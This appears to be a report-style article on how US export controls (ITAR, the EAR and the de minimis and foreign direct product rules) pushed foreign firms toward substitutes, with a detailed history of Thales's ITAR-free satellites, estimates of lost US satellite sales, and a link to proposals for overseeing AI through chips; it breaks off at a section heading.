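# Export controls that spurred foreign substitutes: satellites, chips and other cases

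## How can an export control create a foreign competitor?

An export control is a rule that bars firms from selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires them to get a government licence first. Governments use such rules mainly to keep rivals from gaining military strength, but the rules can also drive customers away. Buyers who cannot count on a supplier look for another, and if none exists, they or their governments sometimes pay to create one. After the United States put commercial satellites under its arms-export rules in 1999, European firms sold satellites with no parts covered by those rules. Chinese firms have expanded their own production of chips and chipmaking tools since 2019, when Washington began to cut some of them off. Both are cases of substitution, which means replacing a restricted supply with one's own production or another supplier's. Analysts disagree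 about how much substitution the controls cause and how quickly it happens. The answer matters for proposals to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips it runs on.

The purpose of the controls has changed little since the early Cold War. In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a control should weaken another country's military "sufficiently to warrant any costs" to the country that imposes it (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2025). The Export Control Act of 1949, the first American law on peacetime controls, allowed them for reasons of national security, foreign policy and short supply. Acts of 1969 and 1979 added economic considerations, including foreign availability, which is whether the buyer could get the same thing from another country. If so, the seller loses a sale and the control denies the buyer very little.

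### ITAR and the EAR

The United States has two main sets of export control rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern the military goods, services and technical data on the U.S. Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods with both civilian and military uses and certain military items (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Chips come under the EAR, and commercial satellites were under ITAR from 1999 to 2014.

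ITAR makes fewer distinctions than the EAR. Under the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), an exporter needs approval to send any listed article abroad, unless a specific exemption applies, and a foreign owner needs further approval to pass it on. Civilian use does not by itself exempt an article, so a listed part in a television satellite needs the same approval as one in a spy satellite. Under the EAR, the need for a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that can receive US goods only under licence. According to a short note from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, *De minimis Regulation*, this restriction covers all American-origin items under the EAR, so a listed firm can lose access to ordinary goods that nearby firms can buy without a licence.

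### How the rules follow a part into a foreign product

Under ITAR, a listed American component stays under US control even after a French manufacturer builds it into a satellite. Lawyers call this the see-through rule. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020) reports the State Department's explanation that a controlled part does "not lose its identity" inside a larger system. The rule has no minimum value, so even one cheap part gives the US government an effective say over the sale of the whole satellite. A manufacturer that wants to avoid this must remove every listed part.

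According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis U.S. content*, a foreign-made product generally falls outside the EAR if controlled US parts make up 25% or less of its value. The limit is 10% for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. Suppose a German company makes a machine worth $1 million. If the machine contains $200,000 of controlled US parts, the company can sell it to Brazil without consulting the US government. If it contains $300,000, the machine is subject to the EAR, and the company has to check whether the sale needs a licence.

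For some goods the allowance for US content is zero. Certain chipmaking machines come under the EAR if they contain a single US chip of a listed type and are bound for China, though exclusions apply. The allowance is also zero for satellite and military parts when the finished product goes to a country under a US arms embargo.

Even when the allowance for US content is zero, only content in the product itself counts. The calculation guidelines, which CustomsMobile reproduces, exclude technology and source code used to design or make the product. A chip with no American parts could therefore escape control even if it was designed with American software and etched with American machines. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified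 US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Separate versions of the rule apply to particular firms on the Entity List and to advanced computing chips bound for China and various other countries.

These differences determine what a buyer has to replace to escape the control. Under ITAR it is the listed parts, and under the ordinary EAR threshold it may be enough to bring the American share below a quarter. Where the foreign direct product rule applies, redesigning a product to avoid American parts achieves nothing unless the tools and software change as well. The rule makes escape much harder, but it also gives a determined buyer a reason to pay for new toolmakers, who would have had few customers under a narrower control.

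### From licence risk to a new supplier

The process usually starts with delay and uncertainty, before the government refuses any licence. *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes American firms losing sales to foreign competitors while they waited for approval. Micron, an American memory-chip maker, complained that undecided licence applications for China were hurting its long-term sales. Several of its American competitors had concluded that the same controls did not apply to their products, and kept selling. Customers could not easily have known which American suppliers would still be able to deliver the next year.

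An invented example shows how such doubt can lose US suppliers a customer. A manufacturer would save $10 million by buying US parts instead of the best foreign alternative. But it believes there is a 10% chance that Washington will refuse a licence after the design is fixed, which would cost it $150 million in redesign, late delivery and cancelled orders. The expected loss is $15 million, more than the saving, so the manufacturer buys elsewhere even though it thinks the licence would probably be granted.

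In general, the buyer leaves when the chance of a refusal multiplied by its cost exceeds the saving from staying. In this example, the threshold is a chance of about 6.7%. If licence delays also cost the buyer $4 million on every order, the threshold falls to 4%. A buyer whose stock of spare parts cuts the cost of a refusal to $60 million has an expected loss of only $6 million and stays. The foreign maker may also fail to deliver. A 3% chance of that, at the same cost of $150 million, adds $4.5 million to the cost of leaving, so the buyer in the example is only $0.5 million better off leaving. The decision depends on the buyer's estimate of the risk, which one well-publicised refusal can quickly raise.

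A buyer who thinks this way will pay extra for a supplier not subject to American export controls, in this case up to $15 million over the American price. CNAS reports that satellites sold as ITAR-free, meaning they contain no parts that would bring them under ITAR, often sell for more than an American equivalent. Sometimes an established foreign rival takes the order. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in a 2002 study cited by CNAS that American limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China were ineffective, largely because European and Japanese firms went on selling it. The new source may also be American-owned, because controls stricter than other countries' give American firms a reason to move production to a looser jurisdiction, as CNAS pointed out in a separate paper (2020).

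Where no rival exists, a newcomer can enter only if the extra that buyers will pay covers its fixed costs, such as the factory, the engineers and years of failed prototypes. In Kyungtae Park's unpublished economic model (Park 2021), a government that blocks a supply chain at a narrow point encourages less productive firms to enter the market, including firms that could not have competed with the original supplier. Unless existing and new firms cooperate almost completely with the sanction, it fails and benefits foreign firms at the expense of domestic ones. This result is theoretical and does not show how often such entry succeeds.

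Then experience has to bring the newcomer's price down. In many kinds of manufacturing, the cost of a unit falls as total output grows, because workers make fewer mistakes and engineers fix the process. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new maker's first unit costs $100 million, that the cost falls by 20% each time total output doubles, and that the American product sells for $60 million. The second unit costs $80 million, the fourth $64 million, and the fifth just under $60 million, at which point the newcomer can match the American price. The first four units together cost about $74 million more than four American ones. If buyers will pay $15 million extra per unit for security, they cover all of the excess on the third and fourth units and part of it on the first two, which leaves a gap of $30 million. Subsidies usually cover this gap, and a government that wants a domestic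 industry for its own reasons may pay the $30 million even without an export control.

The process can stop partway. If Washington dropped the control after the second unit, the buyers could go back to the $60 million product and leave the newcomer with a cost of about $70 million. Economies of scale also favour the original supplier. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger argue that scale and specialisation make other suppliers poor substitutes for a dominant one, which is why the dominant country can threaten to withhold supply. Countries that insure themselves against the threat give up some of the gains from trade, such as the $10 million saving in the invented example.

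### Four milestones

Reports that a country has "replaced" a foreign technology can refer to very different achievements. It helps to date four of them separately:

- **First working product.** A maker has produced something that does the job, at whatever cost.
- **Volume production.** It can supply a substantial part of what its customers need, month after month.
- **Competitiveness without protection.** Customers who are free to buy the original choose the substitute, with no subsidy, import ban or government instruction pushing them.
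- **Loss of the original supplier's leverage.** A threat to cut off supply no longer changes what the buyer does.

News coverage tends to focus on the first working product. In August 2023, the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. The chip worked, but reports of a low yield (the share of usable chips in each batch) left its cost uncertain.

The milestones can come in a different order. An army may accept a substitute at three times the price, so the foreign supplier loses its leverage over that army long before the substitute could compete in an open market. A competitive product can also depend on one imported machine, in which case the machine's seller still has leverage. Competitiveness without protection is the hardest milestone to observe, because an export control is a form of protection that keeps the original product out of the newcomer's home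 market. The evidence has to come from third countries where both products are on sale, or from what buyers do after the control ends.

### Allies who leave and targets who lose access

CNAS distinguishes between firms that the controls target and firms in friendly countries that they reach through shared supply chains. The hypothetical manufacturer belongs to the second group. It can still buy American products but leaves because the terms have become too risky. In October 2020 Peter Wennink, then chief executive of the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing chip patterns, said that his firm was looking at non-American alternatives for some measuring tools to avoid US restrictions. He was describing an intention, and CNAS notes that removing American technology from chipmaking is a considerable challenge. Washington can win such customers back by approving licences quickly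 and predictably, which lowers their risk.

Faster licensing does not help a target of export controls, because the rule is meant to deny it the product. If the chance of refusal in the example rises from 10% to 90%, the expected loss rises to $135 million and price hardly matters. After the United States restricted sales to Huawei, the company set out to build phones without American chips and sought a chip plant free of American technology. A target has a far stronger motive than an ally to develop substitutes, and often has government funding. But it has fewer places to buy tools and parts, particularly when the supplier country's allies impose controls too.

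The Soviet Union was the main target of American controls during the Cold War, but their effect on it is hard to judge. The Foreign Service Journal cites a CIA economist's recollection that the Soviets usually found substitutes within their own bloc. Yet a 1986 CIA report put their chip industry eight to nine years behind the American one. The agency judged export controls only "possibly" a factor in the gap and blamed Soviet management more. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) reviews later efforts to keep weapons of mass destruction from spreading. It concludes that denial slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and spurred them to develop technology at home. A control can therefore both delay a country and help turn it into a competitor, so judging the control depends on how long the delay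 lasted.

### How an AI chip reaches its user

Making the chips that train and run AI systems involves a long chain of specialised firms. A designer such as the American company Nvidia draws the circuits with specialised software, most of it American. A separate company manufactures the chip. For the most advanced designs this is usually TSMC in Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to *High Technology Competition*, an online textbook chapter. The chapter also says that a leading factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes three to five years to build, though its figures are rough.

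The factory uses lithography machines to print the circuit onto a silicon disc in many layers. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer patterns in one pass. A factory without EUV can achieve some of that fineness by exposing each layer several times with DUV, but this costs more and causes more errors. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. Other firms, many of them American or Japanese, supply the equipment that deposits material on the disc, etches it away and measures the result.

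The finished processor also needs quick access to data, so makers place high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips, right beside it. The South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix are among the main producers of memory. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added certain types of high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to its controls.

A step that only a few suppliers can perform is a chokepoint, because they can deny it to everyone else. Replacing the foreign supplier at one step leaves the other chokepoints in place. A Chinese company can design its own processor and still need a foreign factory to make it. If a Chinese factory makes the processor, that factory may still depend on foreign lithography and memory. Each step therefore has its own four milestones, and the slowest step limits how many complete chips a country can make.

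The number of complete chips matters for AI governance because it limits AI compute, the processing capacity available to train and run AI systems. Chip-based oversight means monitoring or limiting AI development by controlling who gets these chips and how they use them. A government could refuse chips to some developers, or sell them on conditions, for instance that the buyer reports very large training runs or accepts location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its licence says it should be. Chips are attractive for this purpose because they are physical objects from a handful of factories. Gallagher and colleagues judged that governments can feasibly control hardware that passes through a chokepoint, while attempts to deny access to software are likely to fail.

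Their history also suggests that setting conditions on trade works better than refusing it. In their account, cooperative nuclear arrangements, which let countries trade and build if they accepted safeguards, were weaker than some governments wanted but lasted longer and worked better than denial-based controls on conventional technology. The inspected countries had agreed to nuclear safeguards, but chip controls imposed by one government on others would lack that agreement. Gallagher and colleagues also did not include AI chips among the five technologies they assessed in detail, so the comparison is only suggestive.

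Refusing to sell chips and selling them with conditions both work only if the buyer needs the chips. A developer with an adequate supply from elsewhere can ignore a refusal and has no reason to accept the conditions. Like licence delays, conditions that a buyer finds intrusive also give it another reason to avoid depending on the American supplier.

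## How did European firms come to sell satellites free of US controls?

European firms began redesigning their satellites to avoid US parts after Congress tightened the licensing rules in 1998. Congress was reacting to two failed launches of Chinese rockets carrying American-built communications satellites. In the 1990s American companies built most such satellites, and China offered cheap launches.

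### Two failed launches

The 1999 rule restored an arrangement that had lasted until 1992, in which the State Department licensed satellite exports as munitions. No other country treated communications satellites that way, according to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*. President Reagan agreed in 1988 to let China launch American-built satellites if it charged prices close to those of other launch companies. After the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, Congress suspended these exports, and each later launch needed a presidential waiver. In 1992 the State Department transferred licensing of some communications satellites to the Commerce Department but kept those with militarily useful features, such as resistance to jamming. President Clinton transferred the rest in 1996, over the State Department's objections.

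By then, two Chinese launch failures that would lead to the reversal of his decision had already happened. In January 1995 a Long March 2E rocket failed while carrying Apstar 2, a satellite built by the American company Hughes. In February 1996 a Long March 3B failed while carrying Intelsat 708, built by another American company, Space Systems/Loral. Insurers wanted to know the causes before they covered more Chinese launches, so both companies helped to investigate. No US official sat on the committee that examined the second failure (Hoffner, 2020, *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*). This alarmed Congress because rockets and ballistic missiles share much of their technology, so helping to explain a rocket failure could also help to improve a missile.

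The Commerce Department had reviewed the companies' analysis and decided that a 1994 licence covered it. Congressional investigators disagreed, concluding that the companies had needed State Department licences and had violated ITAR by passing technical information to China. The Cox Report, published by a House committee in 1999, listed the episode among several cases of China obtaining sensitive American technology. Some in Congress blamed the looser satellite rules, although both rockets had failed before Clinton's transfer and the disputed information concerned the rockets, which satellite licences had never covered.

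The Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act of 1998 returned all satellites and their parts to the Munitions List, effective March 1999. It also required the president to certify to Congress, 15 days before any transfer of satellite technology to China, that the transfer would not help Chinese missiles or harm American launch companies. Loral paid $20 million in 2002 to settle the charges against it, and Boeing, which had acquired Hughes's satellite business, paid $32 million in 2003. David Garner, a retired Air Force colonel who helped draft the change, said in 2007 that the drafters had never meant to put almost every satellite system and component on the list.

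### What a sale involved after 1999

American satellite builders now needed State Department approval at several stages of an ordinary sale. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* lists the main ones: discussing technical performance with the customer, giving insurers (most of them in London) details, shipping the satellite to the launch base and talking to the ground staff who would operate it. Congress then had 30 days to approve or reject the contract. But the department often held a case back until it had answered every licensing question, which could take months.

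The rules also applied to hiring. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* (2009), an American firm that hired a foreign engineer needed an export licence, a plan for controlling technology, changes to its buildings and computer network, and an escort for the new employee. Licensing also delayed small parts. An executive at Com Dev, a Canadian maker of satellite equipment, complained in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) of a three-month wait for a licence to import a connector for a filter that his firm usually had 10 to 12 months to build.

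Some customers in friendly countries chose European satellite builders over American ones. In 2003 the Arab operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly for fear that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat of Canada also turned to Astrium. These buyers no longer needed American approval for the whole satellite, but they probably still needed it for some components, since Astrium had no policy of avoiding US parts. Rob Peckham, a former president of the launch company Sea Launch, told Via Satellite that ITAR had made a significant difference in only a small percentage of cases, and analysts still dispute how much of the fall in American sales it caused.

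The State Department would not license satellites or listed components for launch in China, and under the see-through rule a single listed part was enough to keep a European satellite off a Chinese rocket. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Semi-Annual Launch Report* (2010), Long March rockets carried two or three foreign-built geostationary satellites a year before the rules changed and none for several years afterwards.

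### Alcatel's new satellite

Alcatel Space of Paris was the first European firm to offer a way round the ban, announcing that it would sell ITAR-free versions of its Spacebus satellite. The FAA dates the announcement to 2001, while Hoffner and the American Academy give 2002. Apstar 6, built for APT Satellite of Hong Kong, was the first to fly. APT insisted on a Long March rocket, the trade newspaper SpaceNews reported in 2005, so Alcatel had to replace its usual American subcontractors.

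Alcatel kept a few American components in Apstar 6 but, as far as it knew, none under State Department control. An American part could stay if its maker certified that it was a commercial item under the Commerce Department's rules. This saved money, but Alcatel was relying on its suppliers to classify their own products correctly.

The early ITAR-free satellites reportedly cost about 6% more to make, because Alcatel could not use American component makers' production lines. Alcatel therefore kept its American suppliers for other work, where a weak dollar and large production runs made them attractive. It later ran two product lines at once, because the suppliers of ITAR-free parts could not quickly increase their output. The European and French space agencies helped fund the satellite's development.

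On 12 April 2005 a Long March 3B put Apstar 6 into orbit. *Communications satellite launched by Chinese rocket* (Clark 2005) called this China's first commercial launch in six years. Going first made insurance expensive for the satellite's operator, APT. The mission cost $225 million, but insurers asked such a high price to cover the last $50 million that APT insured it for only $175 million. APT also agreed to pay $120 million for a smaller Chinese-built replacement, including launch, if the first satellite was lost.

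### European parts

European governments were meanwhile trying to rebuild a supply of components. In 2004 the ministers who oversee the European Space Agency (ESA) approved the European Components Initiative, a programme to develop electronic parts that European satellite makers were buying abroad. One reason, according to ESA's *European Component Initiative (ECI)*, was that a foreign export rule could block the sale of a satellite that Europe had developed. The first phase sought "drop in" replacements for ITAR-controlled parts, meaning ones that would fit existing circuits without a redesign. From 2009 the programme aimed for parts that could also compete on performance, price and delivery time, according to ESA (2011).

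The initiative came too late to supply much of Apstar 6. A satellite typically launches 20 to 30 months after it is ordered, so Alcatel must have chosen most of the components before 2004. The number of European components in European satellites overall kept falling until 2006, seven years after the American rule took effect. By the time of Swarm, an ESA mission to measure the Earth's magnetic field, European parts had recovered to 47% of the total, according to ESA.

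A few of the new parts found buyers well beyond ESA's missions. The Swiss firm Schurter sold more than 27,000 of its space fuses, some of them to customers in the United States, who had little reason to pay extra for freedom from American rules. That suggests the fuse could compete without protection, though a fuse is far simpler than a processor or a whole satellite. The programme's goal was "non-dependence" rather than complete self-sufficiency. The European Commission defines non-dependence as unrestricted access to any space technology that Europe needs, so a Japanese part could qualify if it came without conditions.

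### Who bought the satellites

Alcatel merged its space business with that of the Italian group Finmeccanica in 2005, and the French defence and electronics group Thales bought into the company in 2007, when it became Thales Alenia Space. The FAA listed six ITAR-free satellites from the company that had flown by the end of October 2010:

| Satellite | Operator | Launch | Rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
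| Apstar 6 | APT Satellite, Hong Kong | April 2005 | Long March 3B |
| Chinasat 6B | Chinasat, China | July 2007 | Long March 3B |
| Rascom-QAF 1 | RascomStar-QAF, a group of African states | December 2007 | Ariane 5 |
| Chinasat 9 | Chinasat, China | June 2008 | Long March 3B |
| Palapa-D | Indosat, Indonesia | August 2009 | Long March 3B (partial failure) |
| W3B | Eutelsat, France | October 2010 | Ariane 5 (satellite lost to a fuel leak) |

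Later orders came from Eutelsat, APT and the government of Turkmenistan.

A Chinese launch cost about $55 million to $70 million, $15 million to $45 million less than a launch on Europe's Ariane 5 or Russia's Proton. Even the smallest of those savings would cover a 6% premium on any satellite that cost up to $250 million to build. A buyer could choose the more expensive satellite and still pay less overall, as long as higher insurance costs did not cancel out the savings. Such a buyer paid the premium to use a cheap rocket, and would have much less reason to pay it if another rocket became as cheap.

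Besides the price, Eutelsat was attracted by the launch schedule. Its chief executive said that the Chinese would clear their schedule to launch his satellite on time, a guarantee that Arianespace, which sells Ariane launches, would not give. In 2009 Arianespace's chief executive complained to the French president that the order called France's space policy into question. Eutelsat moved W3B to an Ariane 5 in 2010 but kept its sister satellite, W3C, on the Chinese rocket. Other large international operators held back from using Chinese rockets, and the FAA thought they may have feared how governments and customers would react.

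ITAR-free models, including Chinese-built ones as well as Thales's, made up only 9% of the geostationary communications satellites launched worldwide from 2005 to September 2010. Many of the buyers had no choice of rocket. Chinese operators could use only Long March, so the ban on American parts left them with a satellite from Thales or one built at home. Other governments bought a satellite and launch together from China. The Chinese model, the DFH-4, had repeated solar array failures, which must have made Thales's satellites more attractive.

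### The parts that were under ITAR after all

In 2008 the State Department began to check whether Thales's satellites were as free of listed parts as the company claimed. It used a Blue Lantern inquiry, its procedure for finding out where licensed American exports have ended up. *Thales Preliminary Response to Blue Lantern End Use Check* (2008), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Paris, reports that officials wanted to know what had happened to every ITAR part supplied for the Spacebus 4000. They also asked for the specifications and full parts lists of Apstar 6, Chinasat 6B and Chinasat 9.

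Thales accounted for what it had received under 23 American licences and said that none of it had gone into an ITAR-free satellite, but it refused to hand over full component lists. Edgar Buckley, a Thales executive, told SpaceNews in 2012 that the lists would reveal the design and that a French law of 1980 stopped the company from providing them. The licence records could not settle whether the satellites contained ITAR parts, because they would omit any part that an American supplier had wrongly treated as commercial and shipped without an ITAR licence. Finding such a part would have required a list of every American component.

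In January 2012 the department warned Thales that it might deny export licences to the company's American suppliers unless the department received more information within 30 days, according to Reuters' *US squeezes French-led satellite maker over China*. The threat was serious because Thales Alenia Space, which had sales of about €2 billion in 2010, still used American parts in satellites outside its one ITAR-free product line.

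The line of satellites free of US controls ended in 2013. US export rules barred Thales from shipping Turkmenistan's satellite to China, so it booked a Falcon 9 launch from the American company SpaceX. SpaceX advertised launches for about $60 million, within the range of Chinese prices. SpaceNews reported that Thales would need a long-term investment to replace the remaining American parts, and that a cheap Falcon 9 might give customers less reason to want a Chinese launch.

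Earlier that year, Thales Alenia Space officials had said that the State Department was adding ordinary components to the Munitions List to keep Western satellites off Chinese rockets, and European Space Agency officials had made a similar complaint. On 9 August the company gave a different account, which SpaceNews printed in full. It said that since about 2000 some American suppliers had misclassified defence articles as commercial goods, and that the State Department had found no violations by Thales itself.

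On the same day, the State Department (2013) announced a settlement with one of those suppliers, Aeroflex of Plainview, New York, which made electronics that withstand radiation in space. Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million, half of it suspended to cover compliance spending, for violations between 1999 and 2009, nearly all of which it had disclosed itself. According to the charging letter quoted by SpaceNews, one disclosure covered 100 chips that Aeroflex shipped to France from 2001 to 2003 for the Spacebus 4000 and that were later launched from China. Aeroflex had relied on Commerce Department guidance to classify its products, but the State Department maintained that only it could decide what fell under ITAR.

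Hoffner concludes that the Spacebus 4000 had never been ITAR-free. The strongest evidence is the chips that Aeroflex had customised for that satellite. Even Export Law Blog, which doubted that most of the other Aeroflex parts were clearly under ITAR, accepted the State Department's case on these. Thales's admission about several suppliers suggests that the problem went beyond Aeroflex, though how far is unclear. Thales may also have been partly right in its earlier complaint about a growing list.

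### The 2014 reform

Thales had dropped the product by the time Washington relaxed the rules. President Obama had ordered a review of export controls in 2009, and a law he signed in January 2013 allowed him to take satellites off the Munitions List. The Commerce Department made its part of the change in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014). Radiation-hardened chips moved to Commerce control on 27 June 2014, and most commercial satellites and their parts followed on 10 November. Some satellites stayed under ITAR, including certain civil models that photograph the Earth.

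The change did not loosen the rules for China. One commenter asked the Bureau to apply the usual 25% threshold to foreign satellites bound there, but the Bureau kept the limit at zero for the satellite parts it had just taken over. It said the 2013 law required this and that it would have done the same for national security. Makers that wanted to launch from China therefore still had to remove those parts, while sales to most other countries became easier. Thales had given up its ITAR-free line the year before, so the line's end is not evidence that looser rules win customers back.

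European firms still saw a commercial advantage in independence. SpaceNews reported that Jean-Loic Galle, chief executive of Thales Alenia Space, told a conference in January 2014 that needing a non-European government's permission could be enough to lose an export sale. Yet European satellites at the time, including the large technology demonstrator Alphasat, still carried American equipment. In a more recent, undated presentation, ESA said that most electronic parts on its missions came from suppliers outside Europe and warned that geopolitical tension threatened the supply. Thales Alenia Space has shown little urgency about leaving its American suppliers. In April 2026 Space Intel Report quoted the company as saying that US technology restrictions were a risk but "not a showstopper", and that it still spent more than $100 million a year in the United States.

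## How much of the US loss of satellite sales did the controls cause?

American firms lost a large share of the world satellite market after the 1999 rule, then won much of it back while the rule was still in force. They certainly lost some orders because of the controls. The number is harder to estimate because the decline coincided with a telecoms crash and stronger European competition, and because people who argue about the decline quote figures that measure different things.

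### What the market-share figures measure

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) compared periods before and after the change, using revenue data from the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, and launch records from the Federal Aviation Administration. The association also counted new orders in a study with the consultancy Futron, which TerraDaily's *European and US Satellite Makers Competing Head to Head* (2001) summarises. The Space Review made its own comparison in 2006, and The Foreign Service Journal (2025) gives the steepest fall. Hoffner extends the association's revenue figures to 2013, when satellites were still under ITAR.

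| Source | US share of what | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Satellite-making revenue, government satellites included | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | The same, geostationary only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) |
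| TerraDaily | New orders for commercial satellites | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) |
| The Space Review | Commercial communications satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (since 1999) |
| The Foreign Service Journal | "Global commercial satellite market" | 73% (1995) | 25% (2005) |
| Hoffner | Satellite-making revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05), 69% (2013) |

Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are the most popular commercial type. The launch count also includes fleets in low orbits, such as Iridium and Globalstar. American companies built most of these in the late 1990s, which inflated the early US share. Excluding these fleets, the US share of launches fell by 10 percentage points, about half as much as the US share of revenue fell.

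The revenue figures have a different weakness. They include government purchases, and the Pentagon buys American satellites whatever the export rules are. A change in its spending can therefore shift the US share even if no foreign customer switches supplier.

The 25% figure for 2005 is hard to reconcile with the others. The Foreign Service Journal does not specify whether it refers to orders, launches or revenue, and it is far below the 41% of revenue that Hoffner gives for 2002–05. It may describe one bad year on a narrow measure, and it is weak evidence for the size of the fall.

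### Why revenue lags the order

Satellite makers record a satellite's revenue in the year it is launched, typically 20 to 30 months after the order and, according to Hoffner, often three years or more. A satellite ordered in March 1999, when the new rule took effect, would typically appear in the revenue figures for 2001 or 2002. The 63% share for 1996–98 therefore reflects orders from about 1993 to 1996, mostly before President Clinton moved the remaining commercial satellites to the Commerce Department.

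The first ITAR-free satellite flew in April 2005, so these satellites contributed nothing to the revenue figures for earlier years. By then the American share had already fallen to close to 40%. If the controls caused that fall, they did so by sending customers to ordinary European satellites, most of which contained American parts.

### What American firms reported losing

For the 2007 study, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory questionnaire to 274 space companies and business units, and 202 replied. They reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of ITAR licensing, about 1% of US space revenue. Hoffner calculates that this was about 17% of foreign sales. Firms blamed slow processing more than refusals. The State Department refused about 1% of their applications. But a firm needs a technical assistance agreement before discussing technical details with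 a foreign customer, and the department's average time to approve one rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006.

The total may be too high, because the firms estimated their own losses and stood to gain from lighter rules, and some of the customers might have bought elsewhere anyway. It also leaves out lost market opportunities, such as customers who never asked an American firm to bid, which could make it too low. The questionnaire covered only years after the rule changed, so it cannot show whether losses had risen since then.

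Satellite makers worldwide earned about $40 billion in 2003–06. If American firms had kept their 63% share instead of taking 42%, they would have earned roughly $8.4 billion more. The $2.35 billion in reported losses accounts for at most 28% of that, since it may include sales of other products. The Aerospace Industries Association, which campaigned for looser controls, gave a far larger estimate of $21 billion in lost satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, according to SpaceDaily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. That is $1.9 billion a year, close to the $2.1 billion a year the controls would have cost American firms if they had caused the entire fall in revenue share.

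The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) drew on a survey with 3,780 replies. Of the 995 organisations that had used the export control system for space products between 2009 and 2012, 35% said they had lost sales because of the rules. They reported their losses by choosing from a list of dollar ranges. The Bureau estimated total losses of $988 million by adding up the bottom of each range, and $2 billion by adding up the top. Most of the losses were small, with 226 respondents reporting less than $2 million each. But 34 reported more than $10 million, two of them more than $100 million, and those 34 account for at least $520 million of the lower estimate.

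Nelson, an analyst at the Bureau, presented figures from the same survey that put respondents' space sales outside the United States at $21.9 billion over the four years. The reported losses equal 4.5% to 9% of those sales, compared with 17% in the earlier survey. The two samples are too different for a firm comparison, but the larger one gives no sign that losses were growing. It probably also gives a fairer picture than the Aerospace Industries Association's survey, in which more than 70% of satellite and component makers had lost sales, according to SpaceNews.

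In the 2014 survey, 223 respondents, about 6% of the total and roughly a fifth of the exporters, said the controls had encouraged foreign firms to offer ITAR-free products. This figure reflects American firms' views of their rivals' motives, not how much the rivals sold. Some respondents also misunderstood the rules. One company turned down a Canadian satellite supplier's order for magnets because it could not tell whether they were controlled. The customer said they were not, so the rules may never have required a licence.

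### Orders that went to Europe

New orders are the best evidence of a large effect because they reflect a rule change without the delay before launch. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls*, American firms won 16 publicly reported geostationary orders in 1998 and European firms won 6. In 2000 the Americans won 13 and the Europeans 16, which gives the 45% American share in the trade association's study. The shift came within two years of the new rule and before the 2001 recession.

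The numbers are small, and each order changed the 2000 share by more than three percentage points. American firms won only three fewer orders than in 1998, while European firms won ten more. The Americans would have needed 21 orders to keep their 1998 share of the larger market. Clayton Mowry, who ran the trade association, said when presenting its study that it was impossible to attribute all the lost revenue and market share to the controls.

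In some cases the link to the controls is direct. A Singapore company cancelled an order with Hughes for two satellites worth $450 million after the State Department objected to launching them on a Chinese rocket. The Space Review reports that Intelsat in 2000 and Arabsat in 2003 ordered from Astrium because they feared ITAR delays. American firms and the government disagreed about how long the delays were. The State Department told the Los Angeles Times that a satellite licence took 50 days if other agencies had to review it and 17 if they did not. Mowry said the average was 100 days, longer than the 90 days a typical contract allowed.

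The Space Review estimated that ITAR had cost American satellite makers between $2.5 billion and $6 billion by 2006. At least half of this was lost sales to Chinese operators, who had placed more than six orders with European and Israeli suppliers and none with American ones. The rest was from three to six contracts elsewhere that American firms had decided not to bid on, according to industry executives. The estimate is probably too high, because it appears to use a price of $200 million to $500 million per satellite, which includes money for launch and insurance that the satellite's maker does not keep.

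The Space Review also connects the rise in Alcatel's market share, from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, with its ITAR-free satellite. But no such satellite had flown by 2004. If the share counts launches or revenue, the whole increase came from satellites that were not designed to avoid controlled American parts. Fear of American licensing could still have helped to sell those satellites. The French government, a part-owner of Alcatel, may also have helped, and The Space Review called for research into that.

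### Hoffner's five objections

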